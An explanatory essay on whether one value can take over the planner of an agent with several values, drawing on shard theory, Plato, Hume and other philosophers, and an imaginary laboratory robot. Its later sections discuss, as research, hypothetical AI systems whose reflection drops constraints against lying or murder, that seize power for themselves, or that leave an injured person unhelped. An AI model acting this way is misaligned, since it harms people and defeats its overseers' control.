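# How one value can take over the planning of an agent that has many

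## Agents with several values and one planner

In artificial intelligence, an agent is anything that takes in information about its surroundings and acts on them, such as a person, an animal, a robot or a chess program. Theorists often describe an agent by a single goal because that keeps the mathematics simple, but this description fits people badly. A woman may care about her daughter's exams, a clean kitchen and the novel on her bedside table, and which of these she acts on in the next hour depends a good deal on where she is and what is in front of her. Artificial systems that acquire their preferences through training may be similar.

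An agent with several values still has to act as one body, and it may have only one planner, meaning one capacity for predicting the consequences of its possible actions. Some researchers in AI alignment, the field that tries to make AI systems pursue what people intend, suspect that this arrangement is unstable. They argue that as planning ability grows, whichever value controls the planner will come to steer the whole agent and suppress the other values. Judging that claim requires knowing where the values come from, how they act on the shared planner, and what would count as a takeover.

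### Reinforcement learning

The word "reinforcement" comes from the psychology of animal learning. There, according to Andrew Barto's *Reinforcement Learning*, it means an event that follows a response and makes that response more likely the next time the situation comes up. Engineers turned this principle into a method. At each time step, their agent observes the state of its surroundings, takes an action and receives a number, the reward. The agent's policy is the rule that assigns each action a probability in each state, and the agent learns by adjusting its policy to get more reward over time. Sutton and Barto, who wrote the standard textbook, single out two features of the method. The learner has to find out which actions are right by trying them, because nobody tells it, and an action may affect every later reward as well as the next one.

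How much later rewards count is a choice. The usual measure is the discounted return, r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …, where r₁ is the next reward, r₂ is the one after it, and γ (gamma) is at least 0 and less than 1. When γ is 0, only the next reward matters. A reward that arrives ten steps after r₁ has about 35 per cent of r₁'s weight when γ is 0.9 and about 90 per cent when γ is 0.99.

Delayed reward creates what Barto calls the credit-assignment problem. A chess program that wins after forty moves has to divide credit for the win among forty decisions, some of them bad, and the way it divides the credit determines which habits get stronger. Exploration matters as much, because the method cannot strengthen an action the agent has never tried.

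In reinforcement learning, "value" means the return an agent can expect from a given state onward. Shard theory, and the argument about takeover that developed around it, instead use the word for an influence on decisions that past reinforcement has built up. A nurse's concern for her patients is a value in this second sense, whatever reward she can expect on a particular night.

### How reinforcement builds values

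Shard theory is a research programme that Quintin Pope and Alex Turner started in 2022. According to David Udell's early overview, *Shard Theory*, it aims to explain the systematic relationship between the reinforcement an agent receives and the values it learns. "Shard" is the programme's word for a value.

*The Shard Theory of Human Values* (2022), a notice from the Center for Human-Compatible AI, illustrates the idea with friendship. When a person sees a friend smile, the brain's reward centre activates. Credit assignment then strengthens the thoughts that led to the smile, such as the decision to meet the friend or tell a joke. After many such events, the person has a lasting inclination towards the friend's company, which becomes active in situations like those that produced it.

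Pope and Turner illustrate the process in more detail with a story about a baby and a pouch of apple juice, which they present as informed speculation. Tasting sugar triggers a hard-wired reward in a hungry baby. At first this builds only a reflex to reach for a pouch the baby can see. A pouch behind the baby's back does not affect what the baby does, because the baby has no mental model of the room.

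Meanwhile the brain constantly predicts what it will sense next and corrects its mistakes. This builds a world model, a learned picture of how things are and what follows from what. Once the world model can represent juice that is out of sight, the baby may happen to turn round, see the pouch and drink. The reward then reinforces turning round too. Later the baby develops a crude planner, the part of the agent that searches over possible courses of action and uses the world model to predict their outcomes. The juice value, by then a bundle of reflexes and inclinations with a common history, can influence plans with several steps.

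The value remains about juice throughout. In an interview on the podcast AXRP (2023), Pope described reward as "the chisel that shapes those values". Reinforcement strengthened thoughts about juice pouches, not about the reward centre, so the juice value does not push for a wire in the brain that would stimulate the reward centre directly. If an adult's world model predicts that they would drink less juice after such an operation, the juice value would incline them against it.

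LawrenceC, an AI safety researcher who reduced the programme to nine theses in December 2022, accepts the point only in part. Training selects for agents that score well. He argues that as the range of training tasks widens, fewer substitutes for reward agree with it on every task, so agents that pursue reward itself gain an advantage over agents that pursue an imperfect correlate. If he is right, a value for reward is among those that could take over planning in a heavily trained AI system.

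Pope's short definition of shards is "contextually-activated decision influences". The context can be a sight, a smell or a train of thought. Daniel Filan, the host of AXRP, objected that abstract commitments do affect what people eat, since he is a vegan and dieters put their Oreos out of sight. Pope took the hidden Oreos as support for his view. Someone who placed fixed values on biscuits and fitness would weigh the two and decide, and would have no reason to hide the packet from himself. Hiding it makes sense if the desire for a biscuit arises mainly on seeing one, and if concerns that are active in calmer moments can lead him to keep the biscuits out of sight. An economist could explain the same behaviour by including the unpleasantness of resisting temptation in the calculation, so the example does not establish the theory, but any account of human choice has to be able to explain it.

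### Bids on plans

When several values are active at once, the agent still has to settle on one course of action. A baby that turns towards the juice, then towards a friendly adult, then back to the juice, gets neither, and learning should gradually weaken such dithering. Pope and Turner describe what replaces it as bidding, where a bid is the strength with which a value pushes for or against a plan, given what the world model predicts the plan will bring about. No separate part of the agent runs an auction, and the value need not reason about how to bid. In LawrenceC's example, a juice value brings a memory of juice to mind. If such memories have tended to lead to plans that include juice, reinforcement strengthens the habit of recalling them at useful moments. Reinforcement does not strengthen a tactic that the agent has never stumbled on, however well it would work.

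Values can influence both which plans an agent thinks of and which of those it prefers. Pope told Filan that shards do both, but he declined to say whether any single shard does, because he saw no evidence that would settle it. Pope and Turner also think that human planning resembles a greedy search, which keeps extending whichever partial plan looks best so far. If so, the two influences are closely linked, because the agent may never work out the rest of a plan if its first step gets a low bid.

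LawrenceC notes that shard theory does not specify the form of the bids, the weight of each shard or how the bids combine into an action. This gap is tolerable in a theory of where values come from, but it is serious for a prediction that one value will take over, since the outcome may well depend on how the bids combine.

### Why the values are not little agents

Pope and Turner think many shards are little more than reflexes, dormant most of the time, and they estimate that most optimise only in the sense that a thermostat does. They also do not think a shard has its own world model or mental workspace. The machinery for predicting consequences comes from the brain's general habit of prediction and serves both the juice value and the friendship value. In LawrenceC's summary, shards by default do no planning or search of their own and carry out strategies learned through reinforcement. Models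 of the mind as a set of subagents differ in treating each member as a complete agent with its own goal, beliefs and schemes. In the versions LawrenceC has in mind, each subagent maximises a utility function, a numerical ranking of outcomes.

The contrast is less sharp than it sounds. One commenter, who had written an earlier series on subagents, replied to LawrenceC that the subagents in that series could also lie dormant, and that some were merely habitual. The values may not fully share one world model either. Upset people recall gloomier memories than happy people do, so a value active in a bad mood may draw on a different part of what the person knows.

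The argument about takeover relies on the claim that values don't have private planners. If each value had its own planner, and all the planners improved together, better planning would help every value. With one shared planner, an improvement most helps whichever value can make the most use of it. The phrase "by default" leaves room for this. According to the theory, some shards become sophisticated enough to steer by long plans, and they do so using the planner that the other shards also depend on.

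### A laboratory robot

An imaginary laboratory robot has three values. "Results" favours as many experimental results as possible over all future time. "Help" favours assisting a person in the room who needs it, and does not apply when no one does. "Charge" favours keeping the battery near 80 per cent, and does not apply when the battery is already there. The values differ in horizon, which is how far into the future a value reaches, and in scope, which is how many kinds of situation it applies to. Results has an unlimited horizon and applies to nearly everything the robot does, whereas Help covers one room and the next few minutes.

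Suppose a technician has cut her hand, the robot's battery is at 60 per cent, and its planner has produced three plans. Suppose also that the robot adds up the bids, which is only one of many rules it might follow. The numbers are made up.

| Plan | Results | Help | Charge | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finish the current experiment | 5 | 0 | −1 | 4 |
| Fetch the first-aid kit | −1 | 8 | −1 | 6 |
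| Go to the charger | −1 | 0 | 2 | 1 |

The robot fetches the kit. If the room were empty, Help would bid zero, the kit would total −2, and the robot would finish the experiment. If the battery were also at 10 per cent, Charge might bid 9 on the charger and −4 on the experiment, and the charger would win 8 to 1. The cues differ between these cases, but the robot's values are the same.

### What counts as capture

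The fifth of LawrenceC's theses is that "agentic shards will seize power". By agentic shards he means those that pursue a specific goal strategically in every context. Such shards, the thesis runs, end up in control of the agent's actions while the others lose influence by degrees. "In control" could describe several quite different conditions, and "capture" is a stricter word for one of them. A value has captured an agent when all of these hold:

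1. Control: the value governs which plans the planner generates and how the planner scores them.
2. Displacement: other values have lost influence over decisions that they used to settle.
3. Persistence: the change lasts, even when circumstances shift and the cues for the other values return.

Control has to cover generation as well as scoring, because a value can bid only on the plans that come up. If the robot's planner produced only ways of running experiments, Help could bid at full strength and still only shift the choice towards the bench nearest the technician. Control over scoring works more directly. If Help's bid counted for a tenth as much, fetching the kit would total −1.2 against 4 for the experiment, and the technician would have to fetch the kit herself.

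A value has been displaced if it no longer influences the agent even when its cue is present. Help normally has no influence in an empty room, so the test is to put an injured person in the room and see whether the robot still breaks off its work. The takeover must also persist, which excludes emergencies. At 10 per cent battery Charge overrides everything, much as thirst does in a person, but once the robot has recharged, the other two values regain their usual influence. An observer can check displacement and persistence from behaviour, but control over the generation of plans lies inside the agent. LawrenceC points out that shard theory has neither a precise definition of a shard nor a procedure for finding the shards in a given agent, so for now claims about control rest mostly on inference.

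A value can be by far the strongest without having captured the planner. With the bids in the table, Results would settle nearly every decision on a quiet day, because people seldom cut their hands, but it would still lose to Help whenever somebody did. Philosophers since Plato have made a similar distinction between a part of the soul that rules and one that tyrannises.

Merger is harder to tell from capture. In a merger, which shard theorists also call a values handshake, several values settle on one joint policy that still serves each of them. The robot might run experiments at all hours, break off whenever a person needs help, and recharge between runs. Its behaviour would be as unified and lasting as a captured robot's, so a test for consistency alone could not tell them apart, but the two would treat the technician differently. LawrenceC expects agents to become more coherent as they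 develop, but he says he is ambivalent about whether this looks more like a power grab between shards or like shards merging and reconciling.

Capture and merger are the two ends of a range. An agent's place on it depends on how many of the old decisions still come out as they would have under the weaker values. For example, if the joint policy sent the robot for the first-aid kit only when an injury was serious, Help would determine only some of the decisions it used to determine.

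## Plato's tyrannical soul and the ruling passion

In *The Republic*, a dialogue from the fourth century BC, Plato distinguishes a part of the soul that rules from one that tyrannises. Its main speaker, Socrates, divides the soul into reason, with which a person learns; spirit, the source of anger and ambition; and appetite, which covers hunger, lust and the love of money. He argues that people, like cities, differ in what governs them, and describes five characters in order of decline, each the son of the one before. Reason governs the first, the second lives for honour, the third lives for money, the fourth indulges every desire in turn, and the fifth is the tyrannical man.

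Plato writes about desires as if they were citizens who plot and give orders, whereas shard theory treats most values as closer to reflexes. But his account does not depend on the metaphor. Readers can take his claim that one desire rules a man as a claim about which actions the man considers and which he takes.

### The miser

The lover of money, whom Plato calls the oligarchic man, is the son of a man who held high office. Informers brought the father to trial, and the city took his property. Poor and frightened, the son gives up ambition, saves, works hard and makes a fortune. Socrates pictures the covetous part of him on a throne, with reason and spirit sitting on the ground on either side. Reason now considers only how to turn small sums into larger ones, and spirit admires only wealth and wealthy people.

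Here one desire determines which plans occur to a person. The miser may calculate better than he ever did, but the only plans that occur to him are ways of getting and keeping money.

He still has his other desires. He holds down the expensive ones by force because he fears for his property, and has never persuaded himself that they are wrong. Socrates suggests exposing them by making the man guardian of an orphan. Spending the orphan's money puts none of his own at risk, and the old desires come back strongly. Socrates calls him "two men, and not one". Giving him the orphan's estate is the same kind of test as putting an injured person in the room with the laboratory robot. It shows that fear had been overriding his extravagant desires without removing them.

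### How the master passion takes over

The tyrannical man's father is a miser's son who rebelled against his upbringing and settled into a moderate enjoyment of many pleasures. Bad company draws the tyrannical man towards a lawless life, while his father and friends support his moderate desires. When his seducers see that they are losing their hold on him, they implant a master passion in him, which Socrates calls a "monstrous winged drone", after the bee that does no work in the hive. His lesser desires feed this passion. Once it is strong, he loses his remaining decent opinions and sense of shame, and he acts while awake on desires that even good people have only in dreams. He spends his income, borrows, sells his property, cheats his parents, robs them, and finally breaks into houses and temples.

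In Plato's account, the master passion begins with help from outside, and other appetites support it before it displaces anything. Those appetites benefit from its rule, at least for a while. It displaces shame, moderation and the beliefs about good and evil that the man learned as a child.

The Greek word for the master passion is *erôs*, which often meant sexual desire, and scholars have disagreed about what it refers to here. *Tyrannized Souls* (Johnstone 2015) argues that it is a single, persistent desire for bodily pleasure of any kind. Johnstone doubts that it is sexual desire, because the young man also feasts and drinks, and Plato gives sex no priority among his pleasures. He argues that it cannot be a lust for power either, since most such men end up as petty criminals and pursue money or office only to pay for their pleasures. Other scholars have thought that the whole class of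 lawless desires rules the man. Johnstone replies that a tyranny has one tyrant, and that those desires break loose only after the master passion has ruled for some time.

According to Johnstone, the tyrannical man's general craving for pleasure grows out of his many particular appetites and gives direction to his previously haphazard pursuit of it. Because any unsatisfied appetite causes pain, the craving has to keep satisfying them all, so it is also a kind of slave to the appetites it rules. Johnstone compares the man to a drug addict, whose days have a clear purpose while his inner life is in turmoil. The philosopher Julia Annas wrote that Plato's tyrant "would not last a week", but Johnstone replies that a man in this state could be single-minded and ruthless enough to seize a city and keep it. If Johnstone is right, purposeful behaviour is poor evidence of inner harmony.

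Cinzia Arruzza's book *A Wolf in the City* (2018) gives the other parts of the soul a larger role. She argues that *erôs* strengthens appetite until it prevails over both spirit and reason, which then serve its ends. On this reading, the tyrannical man would resemble his miserly grandfather more than his frenzy suggests, since both men keep their abilities but can use them only to serve appetite.

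### Why this soul least does what it wants

In Book IX of *The Republic*, Socrates says that the tyrannical man's soul is "least capable of doing what she desires", even though the man gratifies desires that other people never act on. Socrates compares the soul to a city under a tyrant, where a few people do as they please but the citizens as a whole do not, and the best of them are slaves. He argues that a small, mad part rules the tyrannical man's soul in the same way, so the soul as a whole does not do what it wants.

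Whether the tyrannical man does what he wants depends on which desires count as his. Plato counts the desires of every part of the soul, so he can say that the man does not. Someone who equates what a person wants with his strongest desire will say that he does. But Plato has also said that the master passion did away with the man's better desires, and a desire that no longer exists cannot be frustrated. The "trouble and remorse" that Socrates finds in the man suggests that some of them survive. Even if none do, the man's appetites keep growing, so he is always short of what he craves. The ruling desire does badly too. Later in the book, Socrates extends this point to any soul in which spirit or appetite prevails, saying that the prevailing part misses its own pleasure and makes the other parts chase one that is not theirs.

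Plato's argument fits cravings that return after they are satisfied, but the definition of capture doesn't imply that the value in control must fare badly. If the robot's Results value took over, for example, the robot could get a great many experiments done.

### Reason as a ruler

Plato's alternative to tyranny is also rule by one part of the soul. In Book IV he gives reason the right to govern because it is wise and "has the care of the whole soul". Book IX adds an image of a human figure that contains a many-headed beast, a lion and a small man. A just person lets the man within govern, who looks after the beast as a farmer would, encouraging its tame heads and stopping the wild ones from growing, and makes the lion his ally. Socrates also says that before going to sleep, a temperate person indulges his appetites just enough to quiet them, calms any anger, and then gives his mind something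 worth thinking about. When reason governs, each part does its own work and enjoys the best pleasures it can.

Reason suppresses some desires too, as the farmer in Plato's image suppresses the beast's wild heads. It also has a desire of its own, for truth, and the philosopher in Book IX regards other pleasures as necessities he would rather do without. A critic could call his life a takeover by the love of learning. Plato's defence has to be that the appetites still get their food, rest and moderate enjoyment, which an observer can check. In shard theory the planner has no desire of its own, so care for the whole agent would have to come from one of the values or from an agreement among several.

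### Swallowing up the weaker passions

In *A Treatise of Human Nature* (1739–40), David Hume argued that reason alone never moves the will and can never oppose a passion in directing it. If he was right, any order among a person's passions has to come from the passions themselves.

A later section of Hume's *Treatise*, *Of the causes of the violent passions*, distinguishes the strength of a passion from how violent it feels. Once a passion has become a settled principle of action, it usually stops causing agitation, because habit and its own force have made everything else yield to it. A person under a dominant passion may therefore feel calm. Such a person would pass for someone of steady character, unlike Plato's tyrannical man, who is easy to spot because he is frantic and in debt.

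Hume also says that when two passions are present together, the predominant one "swallows up the inferior, and converts it into itself". He means that the excitement accompanying a passion easily changes direction. When a man is deeply in love, for example, quarrels and jealousies add force to his love, though they are unpleasant and akin to anger. Opposition also stirs up new agitation, which makes the stronger passion more violent than it would have been without resistance, so a sense of duty that fails to hold a desire back tends to inflame it.

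The robot's bids worked differently, because a bid against a plan lowered the plan's total. Suppose that Results bids 5 for continuing an experiment and Help bids 3 against it. Adding the bids gives the experiment a total of 2. If the force of the losing bid passed to the winner, as Hume's remark suggests, the total would be 8. Hume gives no figures, and his evidence is everyday observation and an old physiology of "spirits" that excitement sets moving. The conversion he describes may last only as long as the excitement. In his account, a passion's rule lasts because of custom.

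The poet Alexander Pope had used the same image a few years earlier in *An Essay on Man* (1733–34). The couplet that begins "And hence one Master Passion in the breast" compares this passion to Aaron's serpent, the staff in Exodus that became a snake and ate the snakes of the Egyptian magicians. Pope calls the ruling passion a disease of the mind that is present from birth, and says that whatever warms the heart or fills the head flows to it. In his view intelligence does not help, because wit makes the disease worse and reason "gives it edge and pow'r". People should use reason to judge their choices, but they use it to defend choices they have already made, and when reason does defeat a passion, it removes a weak one for the benefit of a strong one. Of the writers discussed here, Pope comes closest to claiming that better planning mostly helps whichever value is already dominant.

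Pope still advises people to treat the ruling passion as a friend, because it moves them steadily towards one goal while other passions push them in changing directions. Virtue can grow on it as a graft grows on a wild tree, so that anger supplies courage and avarice supplies prudence. The ruling passion remains, but better principles change what it leads to.

### Johnson's objection

Samuel Johnson, in the life of Pope that he wrote for an edition of the English poets (1779–81), called Pope's theory of the ruling passion "pernicious as well as false". He was attacking the version in the *Characters of Men*, and he took Pope to mean an inborn passion that nobody can resist. He objected that people change with place, fortune and company, and that a lover of pleasure may become a lover of money. He added that nobody can be born loving money, because a child may be born where there is none.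 Johnson granted that people who excel commonly spend their lives on one pursuit, but he thought they came to it by accident, for example through the first book they read or an early conversation.

Most of Johnson's criticism doesn't count against capture by a learned value. A chance book that excites a child is the kind of origin shard theory proposes. His remark about pleasure and money does count against persistence, because it suggests that one dominant passion often gives way to another. He also objected on moral grounds that a man who believes in a ruling passion will give in to whatever he happens to desire and tell himself he is only obeying nature.

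### Mastery and unity

Friedrich Nietzsche extended that suspicion to philosophers. In section 6 of *Beyond Good and Evil* (1886) he argues that every drive would like to be master of the others and tries to philosophise in that spirit, so that a philosopher's system is a kind of involuntary memoir. Taken literally, the claim that every drive seeks mastery is implausible, since thirst aims only at water and stops when a person has drunk. His warning about justifications is more useful, because a person's considered reasons for putting one value first may themselves be products of that value.

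Christine Korsgaard argues in *Self-Constitution* (2009) that a movement counts as a person's action only if it comes from the whole of her, not merely from some force at work in her. She reads Plato's tyranny as a defective kind of unity. One obsession holds the man together, but it is only a part of him, so what he does is not fully his own. This gives a reason to prefer merger to capture that does not rely on Plato's claims about the tyrant's misery. But a follower of Hume, who holds that only passions move the will, could reply that the obsession simply is what the man wants.

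### Three distinctions

When people call a value dominant, they may mean several conditions that these writers keep apart.

A value that controls an agent's planning may promote all of the agent's values or only itself. Either kind of control can last. They differ in how much they displace the other values, because a ruling value that promotes the others leaves most of the decisions based on them unchanged.

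A dominant value may also suppress its rivals or convert them. The miser must keep suppressing his extravagance, which returns when the restraint lifts. Hume's lover has no separate anger left to return, because its force has gone into his love. An observer can detect suppression by changing the circumstances, as Socrates does with the orphan's estate. The same test may reveal nothing after conversion, although the rival's force is still at work.

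Finally, a person may or may not endorse one value's dominance. An addict who hates the habit does not. Psychologists of fanaticism study a similar difference between passions that people control and passions that control them. The definition of capture does not include endorsement, because a captured planner would also produce the person's reasons for approving. Approval is better evidence if the person gave it before the value became dominant, or gives it while rival values are active.

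A scientist who has contentedly spent seventy hours a week on her research for twenty years may or may not have been captured by it, and she would say she loves her work in either case. In the same section, Nietzsche describes scholars whose drive for knowledge runs like a small clockwork while their real interests lie in family, money or politics. What she does when her sister falls ill is a better test than her hours. If she visits, and has arranged her work so that she can, research rules her life but leaves room for the rest. If she spends the visit recruiting her sister's doctor for a study, she may be as friendly as ever, but her friendliness now serves her research.

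A father whose child has stopped breathing ignores his appointments, his hunger and his quarrel with a neighbour. Hume would attribute this intensity to nearness, because the same good causes a calm passion at a distance and a violent one close up. The father need not love his child more than he did that morning. This is not capture, because he would have approved of the override the day before and his other concerns return once the child is safe. A long illness is a harder case. If he loses his friends and his health over several years, and still cannot let the child out of his sight after the child recovers, the takeover has outlasted the danger that justified it.

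The miser comes closest of these three people to capture, and Plato describes both suppression and conversion in him. He suppresses the desires that cost money, while his spirit admires only wealth and competes only for it. He approves of his own thrift, and Socrates adds that the crowd does too. His approval is weak evidence in its favor, since he has reasoned about nothing but gain for years. A woman who saves just as hard for her daughter's schooling could have the same bank balance, but she spends it when the fees fall due.

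## The argument that one value will take over the planner

Plato's miser was good at calculating how to satisfy his love of money, but his skill did not make that desire rule him. Skill plays a much larger part in the prediction about artificial agents. Better planning is predicted to give one value an advantage, which leads to further advantages until that value determines nearly every decision.

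No single writer sets out the whole argument, but several have made parts of it. Put together, it has five premises:

1. Sharing: the agent's values all depend on the same planner.
2. Unequal use: some values can direct the planner better than others can, and the difference grows as the planner improves.
3. Returns: directing the planner gives a value more influence over what the agent does.
4. Rivalry: plans made under that value's direction reduce the influence of the other values.
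5. No recovery: nothing gives the other values their influence back.

The laboratory robot shows how these connect. Suppose it plans the coming month on a Sunday, when nobody is in the building. Results bears on every hour of that month, while Help makes no bid and so adds nothing to the plan. The robot therefore starts a long experiment that any interruption would ruin. On Monday a technician cuts her hand. Help still bids 8 for fetching the first-aid kit, but Results now bids −9 instead of its usual −1. With Charge's −1, fetching the kit totals −2. The experiment still totals 4, so the robot stays at the bench.

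This would not have happened if the robot could plan only an hour ahead, because it would have had no month-long experiment to protect. Help lost because it was inactive when the robot made its plan, not because anything in the robot was hostile to it.

The example doesn't yet amount to capture. If the robot also plans on weekdays, when people are around, Help may shape those plans, and the robot may learn to choose experiments it can pause. A value's influence can also grow for a while and then level off. Without the premise that nothing restores the balance, the other four premises imply only that some values will matter more than others in a capable agent, which few people would dispute.

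### A general search and its heuristics

In *Value Formation* (2022), Thane Ruthenis describes how an agent might develop from a bundle of habits into a mind with unified goals. The agent begins with heuristics, each of which responds to one part of the world model by recommending an action. A greedy process, such as evolution or the training of a neural network, shapes the agent through small changes that immediately improve its performance. The heuristics might earn half of the available reward, but the environment is too complicated for fixed habits, so the process also builds a planner, which Ruthenis calls general-purpose search. Given a world model and a target for some feature of the world, the search finds the actions that bring that feature as close to the target as possible.

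Ruthenis argues that a greedy training process would not set the search to pursue reward directly, though in principle it could. The heuristics contain know-how that the world model lacks, and an agent that suddenly ignored them would do worse. Instead, the heuristics come to direct the search. They can give it a problem to solve, as pain does, keep certain plans from coming up, as fear does, or override a plan, as when a sudden threat makes a person stagger back. The heuristics already settle their conflicts by how strongly each one fires, and these strengths have no common scale. If one heuristic's strength runs from 0 to 10 and another's from 30 to 500, the first loses every conflict.

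At this stage the model closely resembles several values bidding on one planner's plans. Then the agent starts to apply the search to its own heuristics, because it plans better when it can predict its own reactions. In a later discussion, Ruthenis gave the example of a person camping in a forest at night who hears a crunching sound and feels alarm without knowing why. The person works out that the alarm guards against ambush by a predator, and makes avoiding ambushes a goal. This goal covers things that the alarm never did, such as strange smells or a waterfall whose noise would hide an animal's approach. Meanwhile, training gives the search more computing power and lets it set some of its own problems, and the heuristics direct it less and less.

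The agent then tries to combine its goals, a process that Ruthenis calls value compilation. An agent whose aims change with every cue undoes its own work, and checking a long list of aims before acting is slow. So the agent looks for one goal that would explain several others. Ruthenis imagines a vain man who grew up rich and likes expensive cars and silk pillows. The man concludes that he really values status, and after that he would readily swap the cars and pillows for yachts and champagne. His liking for cars helped to produce his liking for status and then stopped counting by itself, rather than being outweighed by it. Hume similarly thought that a strong passion absorbs a weak one.

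When two goals conflict and cannot be combined, the agent trades them off according to their strengths. If they are directly opposed, the stronger may suppress the other completely, though the agent may still be able to satisfy part of the weaker one. For example, a smoker who quits for their health might notice that they smoked to relax and to feel cool, and take up a stylish fidget toy instead.

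In this account, the planner takes over, along with whatever set of goals the agent has compiled for it. Ruthenis allows that the set may never shrink to one. Where the compiled goals still serve the old ones, the result is a merger. The model comes closer to describing one value capturing the planner when it discusses heuristics that interfere with compilation. For example, one person will not follow any line of thought that ends in hating their friends, and another refuses to consider that spirits might not exist. Heuristics like these have "an asymmetric advantage" in the final result over one for folding blankets, which has no such means of protecting itself.

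This is a clear case of unequal use, and the advantage does not depend on how strongly a value bids. But most of Ruthenis's examples are vetoes, and a veto on hating one's friends protects friendship without removing any other goal. For this to lead to capture, the favoured heuristic would have to remove other goals from the compilation as well as protect its own.

The order in which inclinations become active can also decide which ones survive. Ruthenis describes someone who is equally inclined to look at spiders, read about them, and flee from them. In a country with few spiders, the person spends years looking at pictures and reading articles, and concludes "I like spiders". When they move to a country full of spiders, their fear seems like an oddity, and they may suppress it. If all three inclinations had been active from the start, the person might have decided that spiders are interesting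 but unnerving.

Whether the fear can recover depends on how the agent learns. In people, according to *Value Formation*, a compiled value is itself reinforced and becomes a habit, so a mistaken conclusion tends to stick. A neural network whose weights no longer change keeps its original heuristics, so it could undo a bad compilation and start again. The premise that nothing restores the balance is therefore easier to defend for agents that keep learning.

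### Turner's doubt

In a comment on *Value Formation*, Alex Turner said he did not see why heuristics should lose control to the search. He thought the search probably grew out of heuristics that were already using planning machinery, and that broad, well-developed shards could go on driving it. An AI that valued people would bid against a plan it expected to kill them, however clever the search that produced the plan. This is an objection to the premise about returns, because a better planner doesn't reduce a value's influence if that value can still bid against every plan.

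Ruthenis answered that in an advanced agent the original values matter less than the agent's interpretation of them. Suppose an AI has both a concern for people and a taste for cruelty, but its concern for people happens not to cover the loss of a thumb. A good enough planner, looking for plans that satisfy both values, will find ones in which people lose their thumbs. The concern for people may be much stronger than the taste for cruelty, but it doesn't count against those plans. On this view, a strong value can lose influence without being outweighed, and a better planner finds more of the gaps in what the value covers.

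The reply succeeds against a value with gaps, but it is weaker against a value that grows as the agent learns. For example, an AI that understands what a thumb is for comes to care about thumbs. Another of Ruthenis's examples doesn't show a value losing. A camper who knows that the forest has no predators will ignore the alarm at a crunching sound, but the camper's wish to avoid an ambush is still satisfied. So Turner's objection holds for broad values that apply to most plans, but only weakly for a narrow value like Help.

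Turner also disputed that a consistent agent has to end up with one overall target. An agent can trade ice cream against diamonds at a steady rate without trying to fill the world with either. If he is right, an agent that wants to stop working against itself has a reason to settle on steady rates for trading its values against each other, but no reason to discard any of them.

### Whether there is a planner to capture

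Another participant in these discussions doubted that minds contain a compact general-purpose search. On this view, planning is a chain of ordinary mental steps, such as recalling a fact or picturing a scene, linked by working memory. It is powerful because the steps draw on a huge store of knowledge and skill. This undercuts the premise that the values share a planner, because there is no single component for one value to control. The habits that produce each step have their own history of reinforcement, in which many values played a part.

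Ruthenis replied that the store of knowledge can be vast and the procedure for using it simple, and that the two would still be separate. Nobody in the exchange offered a test. Even if the doubter is right, a weaker version of the argument remains. An agent that thinks by linking steps still has limited working memory, so it can follow only a few trains of thought at once. A value that tends to determine what the agent thinks about next affects all the steps that follow. It would gain control gradually, and an observer would have trouble saying when it had taken over.

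The premise about rivalry is compatible with shard theory's claim that values have no planners of their own, because one value can weaken another through a planner they share. When a dieter puts the biscuits in a high cupboard, the whole person does the planning, but the concern for health still reduces the influence of the desire for biscuits.

Sharing a planner also gives values some protection. If the desire for biscuits is active while the dieter plans, it can weigh against putting the packet in the high cupboard, because the prediction that hiding the packet will mean fewer biscuits is as available to that desire as to the concern for health. The premise about rivalry is therefore strongest for plans that the agent makes while the losing value is inactive.

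### Reflection on one's own values

Capable agents may at some point examine their own values and decide which to keep. Turner sketched a way to train an AI to value diamonds, and a critic argued that this reflection would undermine the plan. To become intelligent, the AI would need tasks that reward good thinking, and those tasks would also lead it to value understanding the world or using memory efficiently. When the AI reflected on its values, the diamond value would be one among many.

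The critic added that a value's strength is a poor guide to whether it survives reflection. A person may enjoy mocking political opponents and feel only a faint unease about it, yet give up the mockery after thinking it over. Another might not be able to bring himself to kill a hundred thousand people one after another, yet be able to drop a nuclear bomb on them. Reflection might remove the difference in his attitudes by making him care more about distant victims, or equally by making him care less about near ones.

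One commenter responded to this critique with a more definite prediction. They expected reflection to leave the agent with goals that mostly extend one value, or a very few, rather than giving each value a share in proportion to its strength. These would be the values most closely tied to the planning that first does the reflecting, such as a drive to do science or to gain power. The agent would treat its other values the way a thoughtful adult treats an urge to eat ice cream on sight, planning around them without feeling any duty to preserve them. The commenter also said they would love to have a theory of which values survive.

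If the commenter is right, reflection produces a predictable winner, which is a strong new argument for the premise about unequal use. If the critic is right, the outcome depends on how the agent happens to resolve its conflicts, and a value tied to planning is not guaranteed to win. Both views may worry someone who wants an AI to keep a particular value, but only the commenter's supports the claim that control of the planner decides which value wins.

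Turner agreed that strongly influencing decisions in one setting is not enough for a value to survive. He thought it has to be active in many situations, including reflection. He expected values to disappear mainly when they directly oppose other powerful ones, as a taste for mockery opposes kindness. Competition for resources is a milder kind of conflict. Making diamonds and making staples both use energy and materials, but an AI with both values could use the comets best suited to each. He also expected a strong diamond value to weigh against any change to that value that would mean fewer diamonds.

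His argument from trade is an objection to the premise about rivalry, and it applies to the robot. Results and Help compete for the robot's time, and a policy of breaking off for injured people would hinder Results very little over a year. However, Help can influence the bargain only if it is active while the robot reflects, and the robot may well reflect in an empty room. In Ruthenis's discussion of imagination, picturing a situation in detail can trigger the values that belong to it, so a robot that vividly imagined a bleeding technician would bring Help into the decision. Whether Help survives may depend on which cases the robot thinks to imagine, and Results may influence that too.

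### Values about outcomes and values about conduct

Steven Byrnes, who studies how to make brain-like AI safe, argues in *Foom & Doom 2* (2025) that without some conceptual breakthrough, future AI will pursue its goals ruthlessly. One reason someone might expect this is what he calls the Internal Competition Argument. It concerns an AI that has some values about outcomes, such as how many people are alive in a century, and others about conduct, such as not telling lies. According to the argument, when the AI reflects, its values about outcomes will override its values about conduct.

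A commenter suggested that an AI that objects to committing murder itself has no particular reason to build a successor with the same objection, whereas an AI that wants more people to live has good reason to make its successor want that too. The commenter compared the first AI to a person who hates touching insects but is happy for somebody else to pick them up. Since changing oneself is much like building a successor, an AI's values about its own conduct would tend to drop out as it revised itself. If this is right, it supports the premise about recovery, because a successor without the objection to murder contains nothing that would bring it back.

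Byrnes replied that some values fall between the two sorts. If an AI wants a certain man to end up with power, its best plan may be to lock him up somewhere safe, gather power for itself and hand it over later. That plan fails immediately if the AI wants him to have power continuously. The wish for continuity concerns what happens along the way, but a successor could still inherit it. Byrnes suggested, with less confidence, that responsibility might work similarly, since someone who builds a robot to murder a friend has been a bad friend.

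The commenter agreed that such a wish could last but would still call it a value about outcomes, so the disagreement is partly about words. Beyond the wording, the argument threatens a narrow rule such as "I must not do this myself" much more than it threatens a concern for how other people fare throughout.

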